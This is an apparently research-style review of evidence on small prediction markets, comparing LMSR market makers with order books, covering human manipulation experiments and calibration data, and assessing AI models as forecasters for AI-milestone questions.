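The learning program has no loss limit. In 1,000 simulated markets where the true value could jump anywhere, its worst loss was 50,184 units of play money, while LMSR with b at 125 can never lose more than 8,664. It also lost 10,589 with real students, in the one session where the true value stayed below the opening price of 50% throughout, at 19%. Both prices in that session were typically more than 20 points off. The researchers suspect that the students, who each started with 200 contracts and could not sell more than they held,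 were reluctant to sell. Many AI milestones are unlikely, so an operator who opens every market at 50% would rely on traders to sell enough to bring the prices down.

A market with five traders also gives a learning program little data. Every LMSR market in the experiment had more than 100 trades in ten minutes, but a thin market on a distant milestone might not have that many in a year.

Two problems in these sessions could also occur outside the laboratory. In the first session, a student kept buying at a price of 100, at which a contract can never make a profit. About 30,000 of the 47,232 that the learning program earned came from that student. The prizes were gift certificates for the five best returns, so a trader who lost everything was no worse off than one who finished sixth. In the last session, the true value fell from 79% to 30% partway through. The researchers were in the room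 and had announced that the contract would pay the new value, but the price stayed at around 60%. Participants later explained that they had expected the contract to pay the average of the two values.

### Taking turns

The theory of bluffing predicts that traders will hold back when each has a different piece of the answer, and trade early when their clues are separate signs of the same fact. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested this using market scoring rules, varying how the clues were related and whether participants traded in a fixed order or whenever they liked.

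Jian and Sami found that prices were more accurate when people traded in a fixed order. In those markets, prices absorbed information more slowly when each person held a different piece of it, and participants delayed more, as the theory predicts, but they did not bluff more. Healy and colleagues also saw little bluffing under the scoring rule, so strategic traders may harm small LMSR markets mostly by waiting. Jian and Sami also found no significant difference between markets where people typed in probabilities and markets where they bought contracts, which are mathematically equivalent.

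The operator of a market for five specialists can make them take turns, which a large public venue can't do with its users. The operator could ask each specialist to visit the question once a month, in a set order, so that a careless trade wouldn't go unseen for a year. The last visitor before the deadline would still determine the final price.

### Paid manipulators

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published the best-known laboratory test of manipulation in 2006, in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*. They paid some traders in an order-book market extra for a higher market price. These manipulators bid higher, but prices were no less accurate than in markets without them. The other traders allowed for the bias by changing the prices at which they would accept an offer.

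That defence depends on knowing which way the manipulators want to push. Traders in a market on whether a company's model will pass a safety test might suspect the company's staff of buying "yes", its competitors of buying "no", or nobody. The defence is also weaker in an LMSR market. In an order book, a manipulator needs someone to take the other side, and wary traders can refuse. An LMSR program accepts every trade, so wary traders can respond only by pushing the price back at their own expense.

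The design builds on a classic experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, in which an asset pays one of three amounts and traders have partial information about which. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (2020) has since repeated that experiment and did not reproduce its finding that prices come to reflect everything the traders jointly know. If prices in this kind of market are often wrong without any manipulators, finding that manipulators made them no worse is weak reassurance.

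Manipulators did serious harm in another laboratory experiment, in which some traders had plenty of money and cared only about moving the price. They made the price useless as a forecast and misled the people whose job was to make predictions from it. Because they mainly affected completed trades, the unmatched offers to buy and sell remained informative, and a careful reader of the order book could have avoided being misled. An LMSR market has no unmatched offers, so a reader would have only the price and the record of past trades.

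### Known odds, free clues and a short wait

Most participants in these experiments were students, which probably matters less than it seems, since laboratory markets with business people as traders have given similar results. The differences between the experimental tasks and AI forecasting are more important.

Healy's students knew that the coins landed heads 20% and 40% of the time, so anyone who reasoned correctly would have agreed on what a given set of tosses implied. AI specialists disagree about what the evidence implies. Two of them can see the same benchmark score and move their forecasts in opposite directions, because one thinks the system is improving quickly and the other suspects it saw the questions during training. An experimenter can't calculate an ideal forecast for the pair, and the arithmetic that the undergraduates struggled with may not be the main difficulty in forecasting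 AI.

The students' clues were also independent because each saw different tosses, so a group always gained something by pooling them. Five specialists who read the same papers have much less to pool, so a good mechanism helps them less than it helped the students. It may help more when one of the five works at the company whose model is in question, though none of these tests gave one participant the answer and the others nothing. Brahma and colleagues name this case, in which the market is used to get one or two insiders to reveal what they know, as the next thing to test.

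A careless last trader could do more or less harm on a long question than in these short rounds. Other traders have years to correct a bad trade in a ten-year market, but no time to correct one that a student makes just before a round ends. The correction still depends on someone paying attention and having a reason to act, and the long wait for payment can remove that reason. The students got their money the same day, yet one of the three in Healy's order book sat out four of the 64 rounds despite having nothing else to do.

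## Experiments in live forecasting projects

Nobody can calculate the right probability of a real event, so researchers compare forecasting methods in live projects by their average scores over many questions. The Good Judgment Project, which took part in the US intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015, had enough questions and forecasters to do this well, and ran the first large randomised comparison of an LMSR market and an order book.

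### The same questions in two markets

In the project's third season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned 664 people to an order book and 679 to an LMSR market with b at 250. Midway through, they added people to bring each market to 750. Both groups traded on the same 147 questions about geopolitics, economics and public health, with $10,000 each in play money. Everyone who made at least 25 forecasts got a $250 gift certificate, regardless of accuracy. The best traders earned a place on a leaderboard and an invitation to the next season's selected group.

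The researchers took each market's last price before midnight as its forecast for the day and averaged the daily Brier scores. The LMSR market scored 0.211, 14% lower (better) than the order book's 0.245. On a yes/no question, those scores correspond to typical errors of about 32 and 35 percentage points. If the two markets were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.024). The data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 0.005, which would hardly matter, to about 0.06.

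LMSR outperformed the order book with a similar amount of trading. The median question had 74 traders in the LMSR market and 80 in the order book, and both received about 300 orders per question. On questions with many traders the two markets scored almost the same, and the order book's worst results all came on questions with fewer than 100 traders. But the correlation between the number of traders and LMSR's advantage was only 0.17, so the number of traders accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the gap. Traders also chose their own questions, and unpopular questions may have differed in other ways.

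The gap was largest early in a question's life, falling from about 0.043 when the question opened to 0.009 when it closed. The researchers suggest that traders put off large orders when the payoff is months away, and that the resulting shortage of offers in the order book discourages others from trading. An LMSR market avoids this problem because the program always quotes a price. However, the gap hardly changed over time when the researchers measured time by days left until settlement instead of the fraction of the question's life. Both timing analyses also treat each day's score as a separate observation, though prices usually change little from one day to the next. This shrinks the standard error of the overall gap to 0.002, from about 0.015 when each question counts once, so the timing result is less certain than it would appear from its p-value (below 0.001).

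The thin markets in this experiment had dozens of traders, and the median question across the project's four seasons lasted 82 days. A market on a four-year AI milestone with five traders would last 18 times as long and have a fifteenth as many traders. The pattern suggests that LMSR's advantage over an order book would be at least as large in such a market, but the only direct evidence on very small groups comes from the laboratory. There, in groups of three, LMSR did better than the order book on the complex task but worse on the simple one.

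### Selected forecasters

In the fourth season the project stopped using order books and compared LMSR markets with team polls on 136 questions. It ran each system once with ordinary forecasters and once with people who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. The markets had 404 ordinary forecasters and 122 selected ones, and the polls had 430 and 139. The table gives the average Brier scores.

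| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Selected forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, tuned formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |
| Team poll, plain average | 0.228 | 0.166 |

Selecting forecasters cut the error by about a fifth in both the markets and the polls, although the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large as the selected groups. The polls with the tuned formula scored about 0.015 better than the markets, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The two selected groups were also not formed at random, because 107 returning members chose their own system and 85 of them chose the polls. Members of a polling team could also share information, while the traders worked alone.

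A new project on AI would have no past seasons on which to tune a formula, so its poll would be closer to the plain average. Among ordinary forecasters, the plain average did slightly worse than the LMSR market, though Atanasov and colleagues did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Among selected forecasters, the plain average did slightly better. An operator who has to choose should probably look for better forecasters rather than a better formula.

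A selected group can also be fairly small. When the researchers re-scored the selected polls using only two of the ten teams (24 to 28 people), the plain average's score worsened from 0.166 to 0.176. They could not do the same for the markets, because traders react to each other's prices and nobody knows how a smaller group would have traded. The selected forecasters were also unusually active, on average answering more than 70% of the questions and making over five forecasts on each.

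AI forecasting programs show a similar pattern. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, a comparison on the forecasting site Metaculus, the top two bots together did better than the best one alone. Teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse.

Selecting the best forecasters will be harder for AI milestones. The Good Judgment Project chose its top 2% from between 1,000 and 3,000 people, in seasons that each had at least 85 settled questions. Two per cent of 50 AI specialists is one person, and only a few questions about AI milestones might be settled each year. Even with more than 100 questions, luck plays a large part. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between rank in one season and rank in the next was 0.38 for those in polls but only 0.20 for traders, since one large bet can decide a trader's total. The best traders still did as well as the best poll forecasters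 after both joined the selected polls.

An operator could therefore poll forecasters on short-term AI questions for a year, then invite the best of them to trade on long-term ones. The project's results don't show whether people who are good at three-month questions are also good at ten-year ones. Atanasov and colleagues suggest future research on long-term trends and rare events.

### Prices that stop too soon

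The selected traders' prices were too close to 50%. They separated events that happened from events that did not almost as well as the polls did, but their calibration error was 0.021, against 0.009 for the polls.

Atanasov and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the log-odds of every price by a constant. With a constant of 1.32, a price of 80% becomes 86% and a price of 10% becomes 5%. This improved the Brier score from 0.173 to 0.161. The test was fair because 1.32 was also the constant that worked best on the previous season's LMSR prices. The best constant in hindsight, 1.75, would have given a slightly better score of 0.158.

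Some of the caution probably comes from the market maker, which pulls prices towards the opening price when b is large compared with the amount traders are willing to risk. Under the earlier formula for cautious traders, a constant of 1.32 means the market maker had 24% of the weight in the settled price. But the selected polls, which had no market maker, also used a constant of 1.32, and the ordinary polls used 1.5. Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious when each forecaster has only part of the evidence, and the same may be true of prices.

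The constant would have to be larger in a thinner market. With b at $1,000 and five traders who each have a risk tolerance of $200, it would be 2, which turns a settled price of 67% into 80%. A five-person market on AI milestones will have too few resolved questions to check whether 2 is right.

The correction also assumes that the market opened at 50%. If the operator opened a question at 5% because such milestones are rare, the market maker pulls the price towards 5%, and pushing it away from 50% could make the forecast less accurate. With a constant of 2, the correction would turn a price of 5% into 0.3%. In such a market, the correction should move the log-odds away from the opening price instead.

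### LMSR projects closer to AI

SciCast, run by George Mason University, was much closer in subject to AI milestones. The university's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts science and technology events and innovations* (2014) lists computational sciences and information systems among the project's topics. SciCast's questions included whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone by the end of 2017 and when someone would demonstrate a working graphene antenna.

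Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) describe SciCast as an LMSR market. Its users could also make forecasts that depended on the answers to other questions, such as the chance of one invention if another arrives first.

Keeping SciCast's many questions active was difficult. Its predecessor, DAGGRE, covered foreign events, with about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues report in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that DAGGRE paid its users $3,000 a month, and that the plan for SciCast was to have 1,000 questions and 3,000 unpaid users a month. By early 2015 SciCast had more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions, but only about 200 forecasts a day. If all the questions were open at once, each received a forecast about every four days on average, while the average Good Judgment question received three or four orders a day.

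The organisers then offered small payments for activity, which produced dramatic spikes in forecasts, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. Between November 2014 and March 2015 they also paid for accuracy, giving $2,250 in Amazon credit to each of the top 15 participants and $225 to each of the next 135, about $64,000 in total. Activity responded so quickly to money that an operator may not be able to rely on specialists forecasting AI milestones for fun.

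Evidence of SciCast's accuracy is scarce. The project was funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US agency that also ran the Good Judgment tournament. IARPA's flyer *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that independent testing found SciCast more accurate than current benchmarks "by up to 40%". IARPA does not name the benchmarks, and "up to" describes the best case, so the figure can't be compared with the 14% from the randomised test. The flyer also asserts that prediction markets are more accurate than pooled opinions, but the Good Judgment results support this only weakly, and only when the pooled opinion is a plain average of ordinary forecasters.

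Laskey and colleagues also point out that one point on SciCast's calibration chart came from a single forecast, which somebody had briefly set to the top of the range and then put back. In a quiet market, a passing price like that can be the only data behind a point on the chart, whereas in a busy market it would be one of hundreds.

SciCast also asked at least one question that would outlast its funding. IARPA's programme ran from June 2013 and was due to end in June 2015, two and a half years before the drone question's deadline. An operator who asks about AI in 2036 needs money, staff and someone to judge the outcome for a decade, and research grants rarely last that long.

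Almanis, the forecasting project that Bossaerts and colleagues studied, attracted more trading. It had 2,770 users between December 2015 and May 2017. A third of its markets had 33 traders or fewer, a third had 34 to 60, and the rest had up to 217. The researchers did not compare Almanis with a poll or an order book, so its record can't show which method is better, but it gives some idea of what makes one LMSR market better than another.

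They measured the chance that a price from a market that ended in "yes" was higher than a price from one that ended in "no". Trades by people who behaved as if they were informed raised that chance by 3.5 to 3.7 percentage points, regardless of market size. Everyone else's trades had no measurable effect in the smallest third of markets and lowered the chance by 1.9 points in the largest third. Careless trades therefore did no more harm in small markets than in large ones, at least down to the sizes in the data.

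Markets with two or more informed traders ranked events better than markets with one or none, and a third of the markets had at most one. On average, about 7% of the traders in a market met the test for being informed. If five people joined at random from such a group, the chance that none of them was informed would be about two in three. The true share is probably higher than 7%, because the test can only detect people who trade at least three times. An operator who invites AI specialists should also get a larger share of informed traders than random recruitment would.

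Bossaerts and colleagues also left out the thinnest markets. They trimmed the quiet period at the end of each market until it averaged two trades a day, and dropped any market that this left with fewer than 25 trades. The study would therefore have excluded a question that gets one trade a month.

Four LMSR studies in which people bet on whether published experiments would replicate provide the closest field evidence on a single specialist community. On Almanis, which covered a mixture of topics, expertise did not carry over between markets. In the replication markets, where every question drew on the same expertise, Bossaerts and colleagues separated useful trades from useless ones more clearly when they assumed that a person informed in one market was informed in all of them. AI benchmark questions also draw on shared expertise, so a trader's record on some of them may help to identify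 who is worth listening to on others.

### Random bets on Manifold

The projects described so far measured accuracy in markets where most people were presumably trying to be accurate. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested what happens when someone trades to move the price instead. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose whether to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone on each of 817 yes/no Manifold questions. AI was the largest single topic, with 103 questions. Manifold uses the constant-product rule, not LMSR, and its traders used play money that they could convert into charitable donations.

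The two groups that received bets started ten points apart. If other traders had fully corrected the bets, the gap would have closed.

| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days, questions still open | 5.9 points | 41% |

After two months, about three of the original five points remained. The researchers skipped any question where moving the price would have cost more than $2. They also skipped questions due to settle after the end of 2025 because they are less typical of other platforms, though the researchers acknowledge that very long-running ones may be easier to manipulate.

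Earlier work had suggested that markets recover quickly from manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi cite an experiment, published in 1998, in which Colin Camerer placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Manifold is a better comparison for AI forecasting, because people forecasting AI disagree widely and may wait years for a result. Racing bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be, and they learn the result the same day.

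Prices recovered faster from the bets in markets with more traders. After a week, 17% of the price change caused by the bets had reversed in the half of the markets with fewer traders, compared with 33% in the other half. In the quarter with the most traders, an average of 56 per market, 37% had reversed. The researchers excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, so less of the change would probably reverse in a five-person market than in any of these groups.

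Recent trading mattered even more. When someone had traded on a question in the day before the bet, the market undid 51% of the push within a week, compared with 19% otherwise. The market undid 47% of the push on questions that also appeared on Metaculus and 23% on the rest, though that difference is less certain (p = 0.096). A trader who can look up another forecast has less reason to treat a changed price as new information. The number of traders, their activity and the presence of an outside forecast were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the questions may explain part of these patterns.

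A second experiment used a version of Manifold's markets that paid out in money. The researchers pushed 110 prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Within six days, traders had undone 42% of the push, narrowing the gap between the groups from eight points to 4.6, though the markets had only 14 traders on average at the time of the bet. This correction seems faster than the 25% in the main experiment's play-money markets. But among questions with trading in the previous day, the play-money markets did about as well, correcting 51% of the push against 43% in the real-money markets. Current attention from traders seems to matter more than a cash prize.

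In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, cautious traders stop trading before they have fully corrected the price, which helps explain why some of the push never goes away. In simulations, 11 traders eventually undid 40% of a five-point push and 61 traders undid 82%. When every trader adopted the new price as their own belief, they undid none of it.

The same reasoning applies to LMSR. For cautious traders with a combined risk tolerance of T, who ignore the push when forming their beliefs, the share of a push in log-odds that remains for good is

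b / (T + b).

With b at $1,000, a hundred traders with a risk tolerance of $200 each would leave 5% of a push to the price in place, and five such traders would leave half. Cutting b to $100 would reduce the lasting share to 9% with five traders, but moving the price from 50% to 55% would cost about $11 instead of $105. Greater depth makes a push more expensive and harder to undo. Rasooly and Rozzi also predict that pushes are harder to undo in markets where moving the price costs more.

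A lasting error of three points has little effect on accuracy scores. If the original price was right, the error adds about 0.002 to the expected Brier score, compared with the 0.034 difference between the two markets in the randomised test. It matters more when the probability is small and the event is serious, since raising the forecast chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 5% could change how a reader responds. The researchers made only one bet per question, and a manipulator who bet every week could probably hold the price further from where other traders would put it.

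### Rowing races with five traders

*Prediction Markets: Practical Experiments in Small Markets and Behaviours Observed* (Christiansen, 2007) describes some of the smallest real-world markets on record, 39 play-money markets on rowing races at five regattas in the summer of 2006. Christiansen offered no prizes, and 183 people took part after a short post on a rowing gossip site. Like a new AI benchmark, the races had no press coverage or recognised experts, and competitors held much of the knowledge about them.

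The software came from Inkling Markets, which later supplied the Good Judgment Project's LMSR markets but did not yet use LMSR in 2006. Each contract paid $100 if the crew won, and each contract bought raised the price by ten cents, whatever the price was. Near 50%, this market was as deep as an LMSR with b at 250. Near 10%, where many crews started, that LMSR would have been almost three times as deep.

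Markets with 16 or more traders were well calibrated. In the 16 markets with 15 or fewer, favourites won more often than their prices implied, and the error was larger with fewer traders. Christiansen's example is a World Cup race with ten crews, each opening at $10. Five people each made one purchase, and the favourite, Poland, reached only $18.16. The traders may have been much more confident than that, but their purchases were too small to move the price far. In an LMSR market with b at 250, the same purchases would have moved it even less.

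Sixteen traders is not a reliable threshold for AI questions, because it is only where one of Christiansen's groups began, and each group contained between seven and 12 markets. One withdrawal distorted the results for the busiest group, when a British boat priced at just over $95 pulled out because of illness on the morning of its race.

When a market has few traders, a price that one of them distorts may not recover. In a race at Henley with seven traders, the first trade raised the price of a University of London crew from $6.25 to $68.75. The crew was unseeded, and the same trader had bought other University of London crews, so the motive may have been loyalty. Only 12 more trades followed, too few to bring the price back to a sensible level.

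In the market on a race at Marlow, which had 89 traders, someone drove the price of Vesta Rowing Club from almost nothing to $75. Others pushed it back to almost nothing, and it rose to $38 and fell again, all within an hour. The price of another crew, London, fell to nearly zero, jumped to $85 and returned to about $20 in under 20 minutes. A forecast taken from the price during one of these swings would have been badly wrong, but the swings lasted only minutes.

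Some traders also opened extra accounts. Four of the 81 people who answered Christiansen's survey admitted it, and he suspected another four to six from their email addresses. One method was to buy contracts on a crew in one account, buy more in a second account to raise the price, and then sell the first account's contracts at a profit. Losses in the second account didn't matter because its money was free. Almanis, which paid real money to successful traders, had to exclude people for a similar trick. Free starting money gives a manipulator a larger budget with every new account, and it makes the leaderboard a poor guide for choosing members of a selected group.

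## Price records of real markets

Commercial prediction markets have settled hundreds of thousands of questions, far more than any forecasting experiment. That is enough to measure how accurate prices tend to be on a given subject and at a given time before settlement. It is harder to tell from these records what makes prices accurate, because traders choose what to trade, and a quiet market may differ from a busy one in many ways besides trading volume. The records also come from order books, not LMSR markets.

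### Trading volume and accuracy

Tetlock (2008), in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, tested whether prices are better where trading is easier, using data from TradeSports, an order-book exchange for bets on sports and daily stock-index moves. A program recorded prices and offers about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006, and he used only the contracts that lasted a single day. He measured liquidity, the ease of trading large amounts cheaply, by the gap between the best buy and sell offers, the amount on offer and the volume traded so far.

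Prices in liquid markets were no better calibrated than those in illiquid ones, and they tended to be less informative, meaning that they stayed closer to 50%. Tetlock estimated that if a financial contract with a two-point gap between the best buy and sell offers was priced at 75%, a similar one with a four-point gap would be priced at 83%.

Tetlock's explanation is that many people who leave offers standing don't allow for what other traders know. When news arrives, better-informed traders take those offers, and the price moves only once the offers run out. An LMSR program with a large b resembles a trader who never withdraws an offer, so his result is another reason not to set b higher than necessary.

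The test doesn't cover very thin markets or long waits for payment. Tetlock excluded any observation with less than $100 traded, less than $100 on offer or a gap above ten points, and nobody in his sample waited more than a day to be paid.

A more recent study, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026), found that prices were less accurate in markets with less money. It compared Kalshi's prices for the 2024 US elections with poll-based forecasts, averaging daily Brier scores over the last month of the campaign, or over the days a contract traded if there were fewer. The scores count the squared error on only one outcome, so always answering 50% scores 0.25, half what it would score on the Good Judgment Project's scale.

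| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's score | FiveThirtyEight's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| 56 state and district presidential contracts | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because its 30 days of scores all depend on one event. Donald Trump won, so any forecaster who gave him a 57% chance scored better than one who gave him 50%, and the order would have reversed if he had lost.

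The House markets opened six days before the election and drew about $9,800 each. Kalshi's price beat FiveThirtyEight's forecast in only four of the 24 districts. Polymarket listed 16 of them and did about as badly, scoring 0.229 against Kalshi's 0.223 on the same days. Four wins or fewer would happen by luck less than once in a thousand if the districts were independent, but House districts swing together. Crane and Strumpf concede that the sample is too small to tell a thin-market effect from a bad week.

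Their data on individual traders suggest why a small market might do worse. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, which looks more like support than forecasting. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. A market with five traders may have only occasional traders, and on an AI question some of them will bet on what they hope or fear.

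Comparisons of whole venues depend heavily on the measure. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 elections. PredictIt, a small exchange that caps each trader's stake, came first. Prices pointed the right way in 78% of markets on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had by far the most volume. But the venues did not all list the same contracts. When Crane and Strumpf compared them on the presidential race over the same days, PredictIt scored 0.219, worse than Kalshi's 0.185 and Polymarket's 0.166.

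Volume is also a poor guide to how many informed people are trading. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of Polymarket's lifetime volume looks like wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to inflate activity. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) draws its sample from Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets by volume. In the markets that attracted less attention, trading was as concentrated as if 10 to 23 equally active accounts had done all of it, compared with more than 70 in the high-attention markets. The paper classes 68.2% of the markets as well calibrated a week before settlement, but its standard allows prices to be off by up to 25 points.

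### Time to settlement and subject

Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) studied 353 million trades in 429,000 yes/no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le estimated a slope, the multiplier that best corrects the log-odds of the prices, like the 1.32 for the Good Judgment Project's LMSR prices. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme.

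Kalshi's slope, averaged over subjects and trade sizes, is 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closes and 1.32 more than a month before. The table gives Kalshi's slopes for each subject. The last column shows the probability that the slope alone implies for a price of 20 cents.

| Subject | Slope, 12–24 hours before | Slope, over a month before | What 20 cents meant, over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
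| Politics | 1.48 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 0.96 | 21% |

Prices of contracts far from resolution are too close to 50% in five of the six subjects, as the theory of waiting for payment predicts. The error varies so much in size that nobody could correct an AI price without knowing which subject AI resembles. Le's subjects do not include AI, and on Polymarket, technology launches fall into an "Other" group that holds 42.5% of the contracts. The longest period in the study is "more than a month", which groups a contract with five weeks left with one that has two years left.

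In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the prices in large trades were further from the truth. Large trades by uninformed people also did more harm on Almanis. But Le found no such pattern in the other subjects, and the pattern in Polymarket's political markets could be chance. Roughly half of the variation among Kalshi's slopes is estimation noise.

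Half of Kalshi's contracts had 47 trades or fewer. Such thin markets hardly affect these figures, because Le dropped contracts with fewer than ten trades and most of the remaining data comes from busy contracts.

### The record on AI questions

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of settled AI questions on Manifold, Kalshi or Polymarket, or data on how many people traded them and how accurate their prices were at fixed times before settlement. Individual market pages do show the number of traders and the amount traded. In June 2026, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had 248 traders and 62,000 units of play money in trades, spread over at least 14 statements, from benchmark scores to company valuations. A narrower question, Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, had about 50 traders and 7,105 units, and stood at 51% in the month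 before its deadline.

The largest published tally comes from Metaculus, which runs a prediction poll rather than a market. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed all 152 of its settled AI questions. The 64 yes/no questions drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, an average of 164 forecasts per question. The other 88 asked for a number or a date. The combined forecasts beat naive baselines on both kinds. Metaculus puts the Brier score on the yes/no questions at 0.207, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. An earlier outside analysis of a small subset of the yes/no questions gave 0.237.

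The average score of 0.207 is modestly better than the score from answering 50% every time. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, chance alone would typically move the average over 64 questions by about 0.02, so the margin is a little under two standard errors.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes an even older analysis, from July 2021 and also of 64 settled AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. AI has advanced so quickly since then that forecasters today could easily make the opposite error.

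A new tally of settled questions can mislead if it includes questions whose deadlines haven't passed. Suppose a venue opened 100 milestone questions at the start of 2026, all with a deadline at the end of 2029, and correctly priced each one at 20%. If the 20 milestones that will happen are spread evenly over the four years, ten will have happened by the end of 2027. Those ten questions will have settled as "yes", and the other 90 will still be open. Events priced at 20% would then appear to happen every time, and a reader of the tally would wrongly conclude that traders had been far too sceptical. To avoid this, the tally should count only questions whose deadlines have passed, and use each question's price at a fixed time after it opened.

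### What thirty settled questions can reveal

A careful tally of AI questions on one venue might include about 30. Suppose all of them were priced at 30%, so we would expect nine to happen. If the prices were right and the questions independent, four or fewer would happen only 3% of the time, and 15 or more only 2% of the time. Either result would be a fair reason to think the prices were biased. The table shows how often 30 questions would be enough to detect that traders expected milestones too early.

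| Share of such milestones that really happen | Chance that four or fewer of the 30 happen |
|---|---|
| 30% (prices are right) | 3% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 5% | 98% |

A sample of this size would almost certainly reveal the error if traders priced events at 30% when the true probability was 5%, but it would usually miss a bias of ten percentage points. Detecting a bias of that size 80% of the time takes about 150 questions.

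Accuracy scores are just as noisy. If every price is either 20% or 80%, and each price is the true probability, the expected Brier score is 0.16. Over 30 questions, luck alone can move the score from 0.08 to 0.24. So an excellent market could look barely better than one that priced every question at 50%, which would score 0.25.

Comparing two methods on the same questions removes some of the luck, but not enough to make a small sample reliable. If the randomised comparison of LMSR and an order book had used 30 questions instead of 147, its standard error would have been about 0.033, as large as the measured gap between them.

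All of this assumes that the questions are independent, which AI milestones are not. If the outcomes have an average correlation of 0.2, 30 questions give as much information about an overall bias as four or five independent ones. A tally taken over a single year of rapid progress may mostly reflect the pace of that year.

### AI programs as traders

Language models could add some of the trading that thin markets lack, since they cost little to run and can trade on questions that bore people. If running a model on a question cost $2, the expected profit from correcting an error of about three points would cover that cost in an LMSR market with b at $1,000 and a price of 50%. In the same market, the expected profit from correcting a ten-point error would pay for only 12 minutes of a specialist's time.

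In the latest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

Metaculus bases these points on the logarithmic score, so they convert into LMSR profits. On a yes/no question, the gap in points is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the actual outcome. With b at $1,000, someone who replaced the bots' forecast with the professionals' would have earned around $200 per question in 2025, and would earn less than $3 now. But the p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the true gap this summer could have been six points in either direction.

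Both teams were polls that combined forecasts by formula, but four of the ten professionals also beat every bot individually. The questions were also short-term. Metaculus's spring questions settled within about five months, and one example was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Nobody has tested bots this way on ten-year milestones, because those have not had time to settle.

Results from real trading venues are encouraging but small. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) simulated bets at the prices of the time, based on 94,453 forecasts that 18 AI models made on Kalshi and Polymarket events. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more accurate than the market and would have returned 29% on the money bet. GPT-5.6 Sol and one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well. Most models lost money. The simulation assumed that bets never moved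 the price, which is least realistic in a thin market.

They also ran Gemini 3 on Kalshi with $200 of real money for 26 days in April and May 2026. It traded 129 markets and finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. A few bets produced much of the profit, since the return was 24% without the three best and three worst trades. The average order was for about 11 contracts. The researchers, one of whom works for Kalshi, excluded contracts with ambiguous settlement criteria, which would rule out many AI milestones.

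Profit on an order book is also weaker evidence of good forecasting than profit in an LMSR market. In an example from the same paper, the price is 50%, the true probability is 60% and a forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is further from the true probability than the market is, but can still make an average of ten cents by buying a contract for 50 cents. In an LMSR market with b at $1,000, a forecaster who moved the price to 90% would lose an average of $291. One version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market and still returned 17% in the simulation.

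AI forecasters may also owe some of their accuracy to the market prices they are given. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark that supplied many of the events for the later study. Every model received the latest market prices and a selection of news, but the models were still slower than the markets to absorb information as settlement approached.

This summer the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on ForecastBench, another benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in the comparison are a single set from 2024. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

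Copying the price is a reasonable strategy on a benchmark but adds no information to a market. It could do harm in a quiet LMSR market that still shows the operator's opening price. A model that mistakes an opening price of 50% for a crowd's opinion will move its own forecast towards a number that doesn't reflect anyone's view.

### Whether similar models add information

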